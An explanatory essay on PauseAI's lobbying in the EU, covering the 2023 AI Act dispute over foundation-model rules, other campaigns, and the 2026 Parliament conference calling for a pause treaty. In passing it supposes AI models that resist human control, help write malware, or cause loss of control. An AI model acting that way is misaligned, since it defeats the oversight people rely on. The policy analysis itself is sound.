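# PauseAI's lobbying in Europe on the EU AI Act and in Dutch politics

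## PauseAI and how European AI law is made

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants governments to agree on an international halt to training more powerful general AI systems until developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. The European Union was then two years into negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and PauseAI soon began lobbying EU institutions and Dutch politicians. Most of the public record of that lobbying comes from PauseAI's own website and posts, some of which also ask for donations, so its figures are worth checking against outside sources where possible.

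### The movement and its demand

According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks of AI, meaning the chance that it destroys or permanently cripples humanity. Khatsenkova (2023), in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, reported for Euronews that he saw "a real chance that in the next couple of months" someone would invent a superintelligent machine, one that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No one invented such a machine in those months. PauseAI had nearly 300 members at the time of the report.

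Meindertsma told Euronews that a government should call an international summit to agree a moratorium. He did not think a country could act alone, since countries compete just as companies do, and he wanted the EU to lead in convening the summit. Britain hosted an AI safety summit that November, with PauseAI protesting outside, but it did not produce a moratorium. PauseAI has since strengthened its demand to a binding treaty, and in February 2026 it called on the EU to open negotiations for one (PauseAI, 2026). *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account by the British chapter, describes a treaty under which an international AI safety agency would decide when developers may build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. The chapter thinks governments could enforce this because so few companies make advanced AI chips.

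PauseAI's leaders regard the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that they would back a better means if one emerged, but that a movement "needs one clear, defensible demand". That may well be right about movements, but a single demand fits awkwardly with law-making, where the choice on any given day is usually between two wordings of an article.

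PauseAI, the organisation behind the demand, was very loosely structured for a long time. It began on a Discord server. Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation that now runs the international organisation, dates from 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, so it did not exist when PauseAI campaigned on the AI Act in late 2023. The foundation has Dutch charity status and an unpaid board of three, chaired by Meindertsma. In December 2025 he handed daily leadership to Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who had joined in November 2023 and built up the French chapter, as PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* announced. A small paid executive team replaced a leadership group of around twenty people, whose attendance had varied from meeting to meeting.

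Under Fournes, PauseAI has become a federation. Da Rui and Fournes count more than fifteen national chapters, which plan their own work but agree to common positions and use the PauseAI name under a licence that the central organisation can revoke. The chapters are to become separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI US is not part of the federation. The other chapters say it has always had its own leadership and approach, and a statement titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* made the split public.

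### The protest of 23 May 2023

PauseAI's first public action was a lunchtime protest outside the Microsoft Innovation Center on Rue Montoyer, in the European quarter of Brussels. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) said it chose the address because Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful systems. The group also believed Microsoft was in a good position to support a pause.

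The press release called on governments, "and the EU, specifically", to organise a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development until society is prepared. According to the release, companies will not stop voluntarily because they would lose ground to competitors, so governments have to make them. No government wants to be the first to do that, so governments need to meet and act together. As evidence of the danger, the release cited warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI ends humanity. That claim has less support than its wording suggests, because it comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts that only about one in six of the invited researchers answered.

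Politico covered the protest the next day under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels" and counted five protesters. Da Rui and Fournes likewise put the turnout at "only a handful".

Neither the Dutch nor the English version of the press release mentions the AI Act. Two committees of the European Parliament had approved their version of that law twelve days earlier, and the full Parliament would vote on it on 14 June. PauseAI had come to the right city to lobby on the law, but it asked for a summit instead. What it could still have asked for, and from whom, depended on how the EU makes laws.

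### How a proposal becomes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft, usually after a public consultation. It published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021. Two bodies then work on the draft separately.

In the European Parliament, a committee appoints one of its members as rapporteur to steer the text. The AI Act had two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. Other members of the European Parliament (MEPs) propose amendments, and the full Parliament votes on a position. The governments of the member states negotiate in the Council. Diplomats from each country's permanent representation, in effect its embassy to the EU, go through the draft article by article until ministers can adopt a common position. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its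 position in June 2023.

Parliament and Council must then pass an identical text, which they usually agree on in a trilogue, a series of closed negotiations between the two of them and the Commission. The rapporteurs represent the Parliament, and the government holding the Council's rotating presidency, which was Spain in the second half of 2023, represents the member states. They work from a table with four columns, three for the institutions' versions and a fourth for the compromise. The presidency negotiates under a mandate from the other governments and must go back to their ambassadors if it wants to exceed it. Both institutions still vote on the final deal, but they seldom reopen it.

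The Council's voting rules give large countries considerable weight. A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, and those governments must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy have close to half of the EU's inhabitants. When they set out a joint position in a non-paper (an informal position paper) in November 2023, they needed one more government to block the AI Act.

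This is why the last weeks of a trilogue matter to outsiders. By then the negotiators have filled most of the fourth column, and the ambassadors need instructions from their capitals on the few points still open, sometimes within days. Outsiders need a view only on those points, not on the whole law. It is also fairly clear that the decisions rest with ministers at home, who answer to a national parliament and read the national press. A Dutch volunteer has no way into the trilogue, but can write to a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house in The Hague, who can question the minister. In 2023 the negotiators also faced a deadline, because a deal that slipped far into the new year might not have passed before the European elections of June 2024.

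Still, this is a poor opportunity. The working drafts are not public, so volunteers depend on leaks and press reports, and they compete with companies whose staff follow the legislation full-time. A government that has already decided its position has little reason to reconsider it because of a few letters.

### What the AI Act regulates

The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring. A longer list of uses counts as high-risk, including screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and grading exams. Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, keep records, ensure human oversight and show that the systems comply before selling them. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency rules so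 that people know they are dealing with a machine. Most software that uses AI falls into none of these categories and is subject to few or no new rules.

The scheme works reasonably well for a program with one purpose, but badly for what negotiators in 2023 had begun to call foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used as the basis for many different products. Such a model has no single purpose to classify it by. The same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, and only the second use is high-risk.

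Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model. Under the original design, the small firm, as provider of the high-risk system, would have to answer for the quality of the data and the accuracy of the results. But it did not train the model, cannot inspect the training data and cannot fix faults in it. The company that could do those things might have no duties. For PauseAI, the main difficulty is that some of the dangers it worries about, such as a model that helps to write malware or resists human control, come from the model's own capabilities, whatever product it is used in. The Commission drafted its text a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT and made no real provision for these dangers.

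The final Act deals with the problem in a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, its term for roughly the same thing. All providers of such models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act classes the most capable models as having "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from such models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these obligations.

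The Act attaches conditions to models that companies put on the European market, but it does not forbid anyone to train a model of any size. No amendment under consideration in 2023 would have imposed a pause. PauseAI could still reasonably prefer binding duties for model makers to no duties, and it could hope that a regulator with some experience would later accept stricter ones.

### Lobbying without a Brussels office

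PauseAI has no permanent lobbying staff in Brussels, and volunteers founded its Belgian chapter only after a training weekend there in February 2026. Only the most expensive of Da Rui and Fournes's three funding plans includes public-affairs staff for the EU. Most of the group's methods rely instead on having members who vote in many different countries.

The lobbying method that takes the least effort is emailing a politician as a constituent. PauseAI's chapters now use an online tool, Activoice, that lets a supporter send a personalised message in under a minute. *Transparency Regulations and Ethical Lobbying in the EU* (2026), a set of training slides from the Brussels office of the anti-corruption group Transparency International, calls mass mailings and Twitter storms "highly ineffective". Da Rui and Fournes reply that politicians care more about the number of messages and the commitment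 behind them than about the prose. Both could be right if politicians still read letters that voters have clearly written on their own, but a message that takes less than a minute seems closer to the kind that goes unread.

The same slides recommend short briefs with ready-made amendments, because MEPs have too few staff, and public events and panels, which EU officials apparently love. Volunteers can do both. An MEP can host an event inside the Parliament building, as one did for PauseAI in February 2026. This gives the outside group a room, an audience and some respectability, but not the Parliament's endorsement, since only one member needs to agree. Protests are useful mostly for the press they attract, and the five-person protest in Rue Montoyer did fairly well by that measure.

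Timing handicapped PauseAI more than method did. Transparency International EU rates the Commission's consultations before a proposal as very effective for influencing the first draft, and finds the Commission and the Parliament far more accessible than the permanent representations. For the AI Act, the chance to influence the first draft had passed two years before PauseAI existed, and Parliament fixed its position within weeks of the first protest. That left the trilogue, where much depended on the governments in the Council, the hardest of the three institutions for a newcomer to reach from Brussels. Approaching ministers and parliamentarians at home was more promising.

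Organisations that lobby the EU can declare themselves in the EU Transparency Register, a public database of who represents which interests and with what resources. PauseAI's *Legal Information* page lists its Dutch company number, tax number and bank account but no EU registration number, which suggests, but does not prove, that it has not registered. Being absent from the register would not in itself be improper. *Lobbying in the EU* (2024), a legal review from the University of Barcelona, calls the register mandatory, whereas Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a briefing for journalists, calls it voluntary and its sanctions weak. The difference is mostly one of wording, since no law obliges a group to register, but the EU institutions refuse certain kinds of access to groups that have not. As the institutions tightened these conditions, 4,112 organisations joined in 2025,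 according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?*, which also notes that MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

One chapter, PauseAI Germany, does appear in an official register, the Bundestag's. The chapter first filed its entry, *PauseAI Germany* (2026), in January 2026. The entry covers contact with MEPs and replies to EU consultations as well as work in Berlin. The chapter had 101 members that month and named seven people who lobby for it. For 2025 it declared no paid lobbyists and no lobbying spending.

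## The 2023 dispute over foundation models in the AI Act

The duties for makers of foundation models were the part of the AI Act closest to PauseAI's concerns, and in November 2023 they nearly dropped out of the law. Until then they had looked fairly safe. The Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed a tiered approach with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Negotiators appeared to reach a consensus at the end of October, according to Davies's Euronews article *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (2023). On 7 November Spain added an enforcement plan. According to the law firm Akin Gump's briefing *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), only the Commission would have investigated providers, and it could have demanded access to their models. The most powerful models would also have had to undergo adversarial testing, in which testers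 try to make a model misbehave.

Two days later, according to Tech Policy Press, participants in a Council working party objected to any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended a meeting two hours early as a result. By 10 November the trilogue had stalled because Germany, France and Italy refused tighter rules for these models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

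### The three governments' case

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models instead of statutory rules, Euractiv (2023) reported the next day. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets on their models, including the intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines. There would be no sanctions at first, and companies would risk them only after repeated breaches of the code.

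The governments argued that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it and not "in the technology itself". This fits the Act's original design quite well, since a model that can rank job applicants harms none of them until an employer uses it to do so. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the governments also objected to "untested norms". They had a point, since in 2023 there was no established way to test whether a model was dangerous. Legislators would have been imposing duties that companies and regulators did not yet know how to carry out, and an EU law is much harder to correct than a code of conduct.

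Industry groups made a related objection in a joint letter of 23 November. DigitalEurope (2023), the trade association that published it, argued that nobody can measure whether a model is "very capable" or "high-impact", so a law that relied on those terms would soon be out of date. The signatories said complying with the Act would cost a company of 50 people well over €300,000. According to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*, they also pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI and only 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) were in the EU.

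The cost figure is weaker evidence for the non-paper than it looks. Most companies of that size build products on someone else's model, and the three governments proposed to keep the rules for high-risk products. Under their plan, a 50-person recruitment software company would have paid about as much to comply, and possibly more if the model's maker did not have to help it.

The governments also had national companies to protect. Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, pointed to Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from SAP and Bosch, and to Mistral, its French counterpart. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022, led Mistral's lobbying. *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), an open letter from the European AI ethics group AI4People, instead accused the three governments of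 serving non-European interests. Meyer's explanation of their motive seems more likely, although American companies would also have gained from the exemption. A government that feared permanent dependence on American models had a serious reason to give two young European companies room to catch up.

### The case for binding rules

Supporters of binding rules disputed the claim that a model is not itself a product. One was the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that had called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments in March 2023. It noted in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. Supporters also argued that a fault in a model sold to thousands of businesses would reach all of them, and that rules for specific uses would miss the dangers that come from a model's own capabilities.

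They also argued that an exemption would only shift the costs to the wrong companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, expected the non-paper's approach to burden mainly everyday uses of AI and smaller businesses, while a handful of large developers regulated themselves. This is a strong reply to the industry letter because it starts from the same concern about small companies and reaches the opposite conclusion. Small companies did not all side with the three governments. According to AI4People, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 businesses, wanted the EU to regulate foundation models.

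Much of the creative sector wanted developers to disclose what they had trained their models on. The European Writers' Council (2023), which represents 220,000 writers and translators, joined an appeal of 14 November against giving in to technology companies. Disclosure has little to do with extinction, but the demand for it put a large, well-organised lobby on the same side as people worried about extinction.

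The German conservative MEP Axel Voss probably did the most to narrow the dispute. He rejected the non-paper in a post that Meyer quoted, but added that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, which was what Parliament was asking for. If he was right, the two sides disagreed more about whether anyone could enforce a responsible developer's duties than about what those duties were.

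### From deadlock to agreement

Neither the non-paper's supporters nor those who wanted statutory rules for foundation models could pass their own version. By 21 November, Table.Media was reporting that Parliament's negotiators had already rejected the non-paper and that the Council was not expected to reach a qualified majority for statutory rules.

The Commission then offered a compromise. According to Meyer, its text avoided the term "foundation models" but required makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. He called this "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted and thought the talks would quite probably run into 2024.

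A technical meeting on 27 November made no progress. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, MEPs would accept a code of conduct if it came with basic legal duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for those with systemic risks. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes. The next day, to prepare for the final trilogue, it sent the ambassadors the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note marked LIMITE, meaning its circulation was restricted. The ambassadors were due to discuss a revised mandate on foundation models on 1 December.

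The final trilogue opened on 6 December, and the negotiators announced a political agreement on the night of 8 December. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk. They also kept codes of practice as a way to meet these duties.

The negotiators also had to answer the objection that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact". They chose to measure the computation used in training and set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common rule of thumb puts this computation at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

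This measure is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, since a better-designed model can do more with less computation. Models above the threshold are therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, but providers can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. In December 2023 the threshold probably covered GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, but no European model. The exemptions for open-source models did not cover those with systemic risk. Mistral therefore failed to keep foundation models out of the law, but escaped the heavier duties for the time being.

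### What PauseAI did

There is very little documentation of PauseAI's part in the dispute. PauseAI's list of protests has fourteen entries from May to 1 November 2023, two of them marked as not officially its own. The next entry is a protest planned for 12 February 2024 outside OpenAI in San Francisco. The breakdown of the talks, the non-paper and the agreement all happened between those two dates. The milestones on PauseAI's *About Us* page skip the same period, going from the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park to the San Francisco protest. PauseAI's index of its web pages from early 2026 includes a tool for emailing politicians and a page of lobbying tips, but no page with the AI Act in its title.

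PauseAI organised largely through Discord, and it could have asked supporters there, on X or in a newsletter to email ministers, permanent representations or MEPs without the request appearing on its website or in a list of protests. PauseAI's lists give no date, addressee, wording or number of messages for such a call, so it is unclear how large any such campaign was or whether anyone in government noticed it.

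PauseAI was busy with protests that autumn. In late October, Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, sent its supporters an update covering PauseAI's international protest on 21 October and its upcoming one at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Park protest took place nine days before the trilogue stalled. After weeks of work on the summit in England, PauseAI's few hundred volunteers may have had little energy left for a dispute in a Council working party.

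It is also unclear how much PauseAI should have cared about the dispute, since no version of the Act would have imposed a pause. But the Future of Life Institute, which had also called for a pause, put considerable effort into defending the Act, so wanting a pause did not rule out lobbying for something weaker.

### The other campaigns

Other groups ran several better-documented campaigns in the same weeks. ControlAI, a British campaign group that also warns of extinction from AI, commissioned a YouGov poll in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and published it on 29 November, two days before the ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models. The choice of countries made sense because France, Germany and Italy had signed the non-paper and Spain was chairing the negotiations.

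Davies reported that more than two-thirds of respondents supported regulating foundation models. More than 80% wanted the companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage, rather than the smaller businesses and users further down the chain. The poll is decent evidence that the exemption lacked popular support, but weaker evidence of what voters wanted from the Act. Few respondents are likely to have had a settled view on foundation models, and most people asked to choose between a large technology company and a small business will side with the small business.

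The Future of Life Institute ran a campaign under the hashtag #SaveTheEUAIAct, which it described to more than 41,000 newsletter subscribers in *Save the EU AI Act*. Avaaz, an online campaigning organisation, wrote to negotiators that nearly 240,000 Europeans supported its demand to reject voluntary codes as a substitute for law. The institute and several digital rights groups signed the letter, but Avaaz does not list PauseAI among the signatories. In *EU* (2023), Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments not to give in to the technology industry's claims about heavy-handed regulation.

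In Italy, Hermes Center, the digital rights group behind *Don't Spy EU*, identified politicians and Italy's permanent representatives in Brussels as people who could change the government's position, and asked academics and professional associations for support. One would expect a similar campaign from PauseAI, but Hermes Center, unlike PauseAI, left a public account of whom it was trying to reach.

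The companies had far better access than any of these groups. Social Europe (2023) reported that corporate interests accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI that year and 86% of those held by high-level Commission officials. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, used internal documents to argue that large technology companies had pushed to weaken the rules on foundation models with help from major member states. Despite the companies' access, MEPs insisted on binding rules.

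### Who could claim credit

ControlAI states on its website, under *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, that it "defeated" the exemption. The exemption did fail, but the order of events counts against the claim that ControlAI caused this. Parliament had adopted binding duties in June and rejected the non-paper more than a week before the poll came out. The Commission's compromise, which already contained some legal duties for the most powerful models, also came before the poll.

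The negotiating positions explain much of the result, without reference to any campaign. The three governments were close to being able to block the Act, but they needed Parliament's agreement to pass a version with the exemption. Parliament did not agree, and the coming elections left little time for its position to change. The lawyer Benedikt Kohn, whom Meyer quoted, thought failure would be a bitter blow for everyone involved. A deal with some binding duties, a code of practice and a threshold that no European model reached gave each side some of what it wanted.

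Campaigning may still have had some effect. On 15 November Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei had mentioned that the dispute could be resolved by leaving foundation models to a future AI board and later implementing rules, an option he disliked but had considered. Petitions, polls and press coverage may have made it easier for negotiators like him to hold out, and harder for ministers to defend the non-paper at home. ControlAI's more modest claim, that it drew media and public attention to the exemption, is easier to accept, since Euronews covered its poll.

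Even so, any credit has to be shared, because writers, small-business associations, human rights groups and AI safety groups all pressed for much the same outcome. In its *Annual Report 2023*, the European AI & Society Fund, which finances civil society groups, credited its partners' work during the final negotiations with helping to secure human rights safeguards. These organisations all have donors to report to, and none can know how the trilogue would have ended without its own campaign.

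There is no comparable claim to test for PauseAI. Agence Europe's account of the deadlock on 27 November names Amnesty and several industry groups among those who reacted, and Davies names ControlAI and Atomium, the organisation behind the AI4People letter. Neither mentions PauseAI. Its protests that year perhaps deserve a small share of the credit for getting newspapers to cover extinction risk. Any more specific claim of influence would need evidence that a message from PauseAI reached a negotiator or a minister.

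### The rules since the agreement

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. It entered into force in August 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August 2025. In the meantime, the Commission's new AI Office had to organise the drafting of the Code of Practice, and much of the 2023 argument resumed during the drafting. Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year that MEPs who had worked on the Act feared the office would weaken it in "dangerous, undemocratic" ways, under pressure from technology companies and the Trump administration.

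The Code was due in early May 2025 and came out on 10 July. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. A week before publication, business leaders in the EU AI Champions Initiative asked the Commission for a two-year "clock stop" on the Act. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) put their number at more than 45, and Pinsent Masons (2025) put it at 50. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation and wanted time to simplify it. Because the Code was late, companies could fairly object that they had only weeks to prepare.

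The Commission refused the delay, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Mistral, which had asked for the delay, signed the Code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta declined to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act but has to show its compliance in another way.

Industry got more of what it wanted in 2026, when EU negotiators agreed on amendments known as the AI Omnibus. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, described the package as close to adoption and reported that it would postpone the duties for high-risk systems by nearly two years. The proposed delay also came to a vote in the Tweede Kamer. *EU*, a joint appeal by Amnesty International and eight other organisations, asked Parliament and the Council to reject the deal. The postponement reverses the priorities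 of the 2023 non-paper, in which France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves. The rules for models now apply, while most of those for high-risk uses are delayed.

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect before the Commission's power to fine them. The Commission can impose fines only from 2 August 2026, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

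The powers may nonetheless cover earlier stages of development than the product-safety model suggests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises an argument by the analyst Farrell about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Farrell thinks the AI Office has a legal basis to seek some oversight of Mythos because the Act covers systemic risks over a model's whole life, including the first stage of training. This holds only if Anthropic plans to release the model in the EU. A developer can still train its most dangerous model if it keeps that model out of Europe. European legislation cannot easily close this gap, and PauseAI hopes to close it with a treaty.

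## The call on the European Parliament for a treaty to pause frontier AI

Twelve MEPs asked for international talks on powerful AI before PauseAI existed. In April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause, Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* that they shared some of the institute's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They endorsed what they called the letter's core message, that AI was changing fast enough to need significant political attention. This understated the letter, which also asked companies to stop training their largest models, a request the MEPs did not repeat.

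The twelve MEPs promised instead to write rules for foundation models into the AI Act. They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a summit on principles for very powerful AI, and invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to show restraint. All twelve were working on the Act, most of them as rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs (MEPs who follow a text for their political groups), and they ranged from Greens to national conservatives. The following month, PauseAI's five protesters in Rue Montoyer asked for a summit, which these MEPs had already called for.

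Contact between PauseAI and MEPs over the next two and a half years is poorly documented. A history of the period by PauseAI's leaders mentions volunteers contacting policymakers, but the first MEPs it names are those at a Brussels conference in February 2026. Meanwhile, some MEPs had moved closer to PauseAI's position. Euronews (2025) reported that Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, who had both signed the 2023 letter, joined Nobel laureates in urging governments to agree by 2026 on "red lines", or uses of AI that should never be allowed.

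### The conference of 23 February 2026

PauseAI held its conference inside the Parliament on the last day of PauseCon Brussels, a training weekend for about eighty volunteers from fifteen countries. The British chapter ran the weekend for the international organisation, and a volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, initiated and funded it. PauseAI had planned it for December 2025. According to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, several speakers and attendees could not come so close to Christmas, and rescheduling allowed PauseAI to secure Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

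Ondřej Kolář, a Czech centre-right MEP, hosted the conference. PauseAI counted eight MEPs in attendance, just over 1% of the Parliament's 720 members, along with aides and journalists, and said the panellists came from four political families. Its report, *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, names only four of the MEPs, from three political groups: Kolář, Benifei, the Belgian Green Saskia Bricmont, and Victor Negrescu, a Romanian social democrat and vice-president of the Parliament. Nearly all the detail about what the MEPs said comes from PauseAI and its British chapter, which had a strong incentive to pick the most encouraging remarks.

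Russell told the meeting that the world was "on a trajectory towards a loss of control". He said most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10 and 50 per cent if companies build a superintelligence. His claim goes further than the survey behind PauseAI's first press release, in which only about half of respondents gave a figure of 10 per cent or more. Kolář said that "something terrible might happen" if legislators did not regulate the pace of development.

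The discussion also covered autonomous weapons and jobs. PauseAI quotes Benifei as saying that the International Monetary Fund expects AI to replace 60% of roles in advanced economies. In 2024, the fund estimated that AI would affect about 60% of jobs there, and that roughly half of those could benefit.

That afternoon about 100 people demonstrated in Place du Luxembourg, outside the Parliament. They gathered around a large black box that represented the opacity of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. In its original invitation, *PauseCon Brussels 2025*, PauseAI had aimed for its "biggest ever protest". Five days after the demonstration, a march in London drew around 300 people, although about half came with Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's present harms.

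PauseAI demanded that the EU open negotiations for a global treaty to pause frontier AI beyond the current state of the art until safety research had demonstrably progressed. It wanted international oversight in place before developers scaled up further, with monitoring of computing power, mandatory safety evaluations and enforceable red lines. It also wanted the EU to champion democratic control over decisions about AI.

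The Parliament could not have met the first demand by itself. The Council authorises the EU's international negotiations, normally on a recommendation from the Commission. MEPs can urge the Council to authorise talks, and for many agreements the Parliament must consent to the final text. The MEPs at the conference could support the demand through speeches, questions to the Commission and votes on non-binding resolutions.

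### A treaty or a stricter Code of Practice

Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the MEPs that the AI Act was an important law but "was not designed to address the existential risk" from a race to superintelligence. He wanted the EU to start work on a treaty even if the United States stayed out, as it clearly intended to. At a summit in India that month, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios had said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

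Fournes answered that countries had built the Paris climate agreement despite years of American resistance, and that the EU's data protection law had changed practices worldwide without American participation.

Neither precedent fits very well. The United States helped to negotiate the Paris agreement and joined it in 2016, but has since left it twice. A climate treaty also does some good without one large emitter, because any cut in emissions helps, whereas a pause would achieve little if the country with most of the leading developers ignored it. European data protection law reached American companies because they wanted European customers. That gives the EU leverage over what companies sell in Europe but not over what they train in California, which is also the main gap in the AI Act. Fournes mentioned a form of leverage that could affect training itself, which is Europe's role in making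 the machines that produce advanced chips.

His argument about timing is better. American administrations change, he said, and "the framework must be ready when they do". Treaties take years to draft, so countries that began now would have something to offer a more willing president. This supports preparing a treaty, but it does not show that a treaty without the United States would slow anyone down in the meantime.

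Benifei made a more modest proposal, to use the Act's voluntary Code of Practice. PauseAI and its British chapter describe it differently. PauseAI's leaders wrote in their mid-2026 funding appeal that the conference led him to suggest extending the Code "towards conditional restrictions on development beyond capability thresholds". According to PauseAI UK, he argued that the Act is more than product regulation and that the Code could cover internal deployment, a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them.

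These are quite different policies. Rules on internal deployment would let a company train any model but make it manage the risks of, for example, using an unreleased model for its own research. Restrictions beyond a capability threshold could stop training until the company met certain conditions, which is much closer to a pause. Benifei may have suggested both, but PauseAI UK's version is easier to believe because it is less convenient for PauseAI. PauseAI's report of the day mentions neither policy, and his only remarks in it on loss of control are that the threat is real and that "we need to deal with the risk".

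The stronger version would also be a smaller change than it sounds. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter already commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. Under the stronger version, a regulator would set the criteria. Benifei could not make that change, because the Commission's AI Office oversees the Code. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, so a company that disliked the change could decline too. PauseAI's claim that the conference "led" him to the idea is also doubtful, because he had been calling for rules on powerful AI since 2023.

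### Competitiveness and the American refusal

Many European politicians worried about falling behind in AI and thought a pause would set Europe back further. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes the Commission that took office in late 2024 as committed, unlike its predecessor, to competitiveness and simpler rules. The pause that European leaders called for in 2025 was in applying the AI Act, not in developing AI.

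The mood had shifted somewhat by the autumn of 2026, when von der Leyen used her State of the Union speech to echo a warning about advanced AI from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. MEPs' responses were mixed, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). President Trump was still promoting "super intelligence" at the United Nations that September while other leaders pushed for safeguards, as Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported.

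The Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) described broad support for international cooperation, including with China, and sharp disagreement about regulation at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more rules while European developers fell behind. She argued that Europe could not expect to shape global rules for a technology unless it was also a leader in developing it.

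Kokalari argued against regulation in general, and her argument is weaker against the treaty PauseAI wants. That treaty would stop development beyond the current state of the art, so a European company behind the leaders could keep building until it caught up. The leaders, nearly all American or Chinese, would have to stop at once. A government that still hoped for a European company to take the lead would lose something, but a smaller lead for American companies might suit most European governments. The sceptics' point about where developers are based is harder to answer, and PauseAI partly accepts it, since it says it would never ask for a unilateral pause.

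Several speakers in the debate came close to PauseAI's second demand. Lagodinsky called for "a strategic AI restraint treaty", modelled on arms control, that would bind the United States and China. Voss proposed an international inspection regime like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market. Neither is reported to have asked for a halt. Soares does not mention PauseAI.

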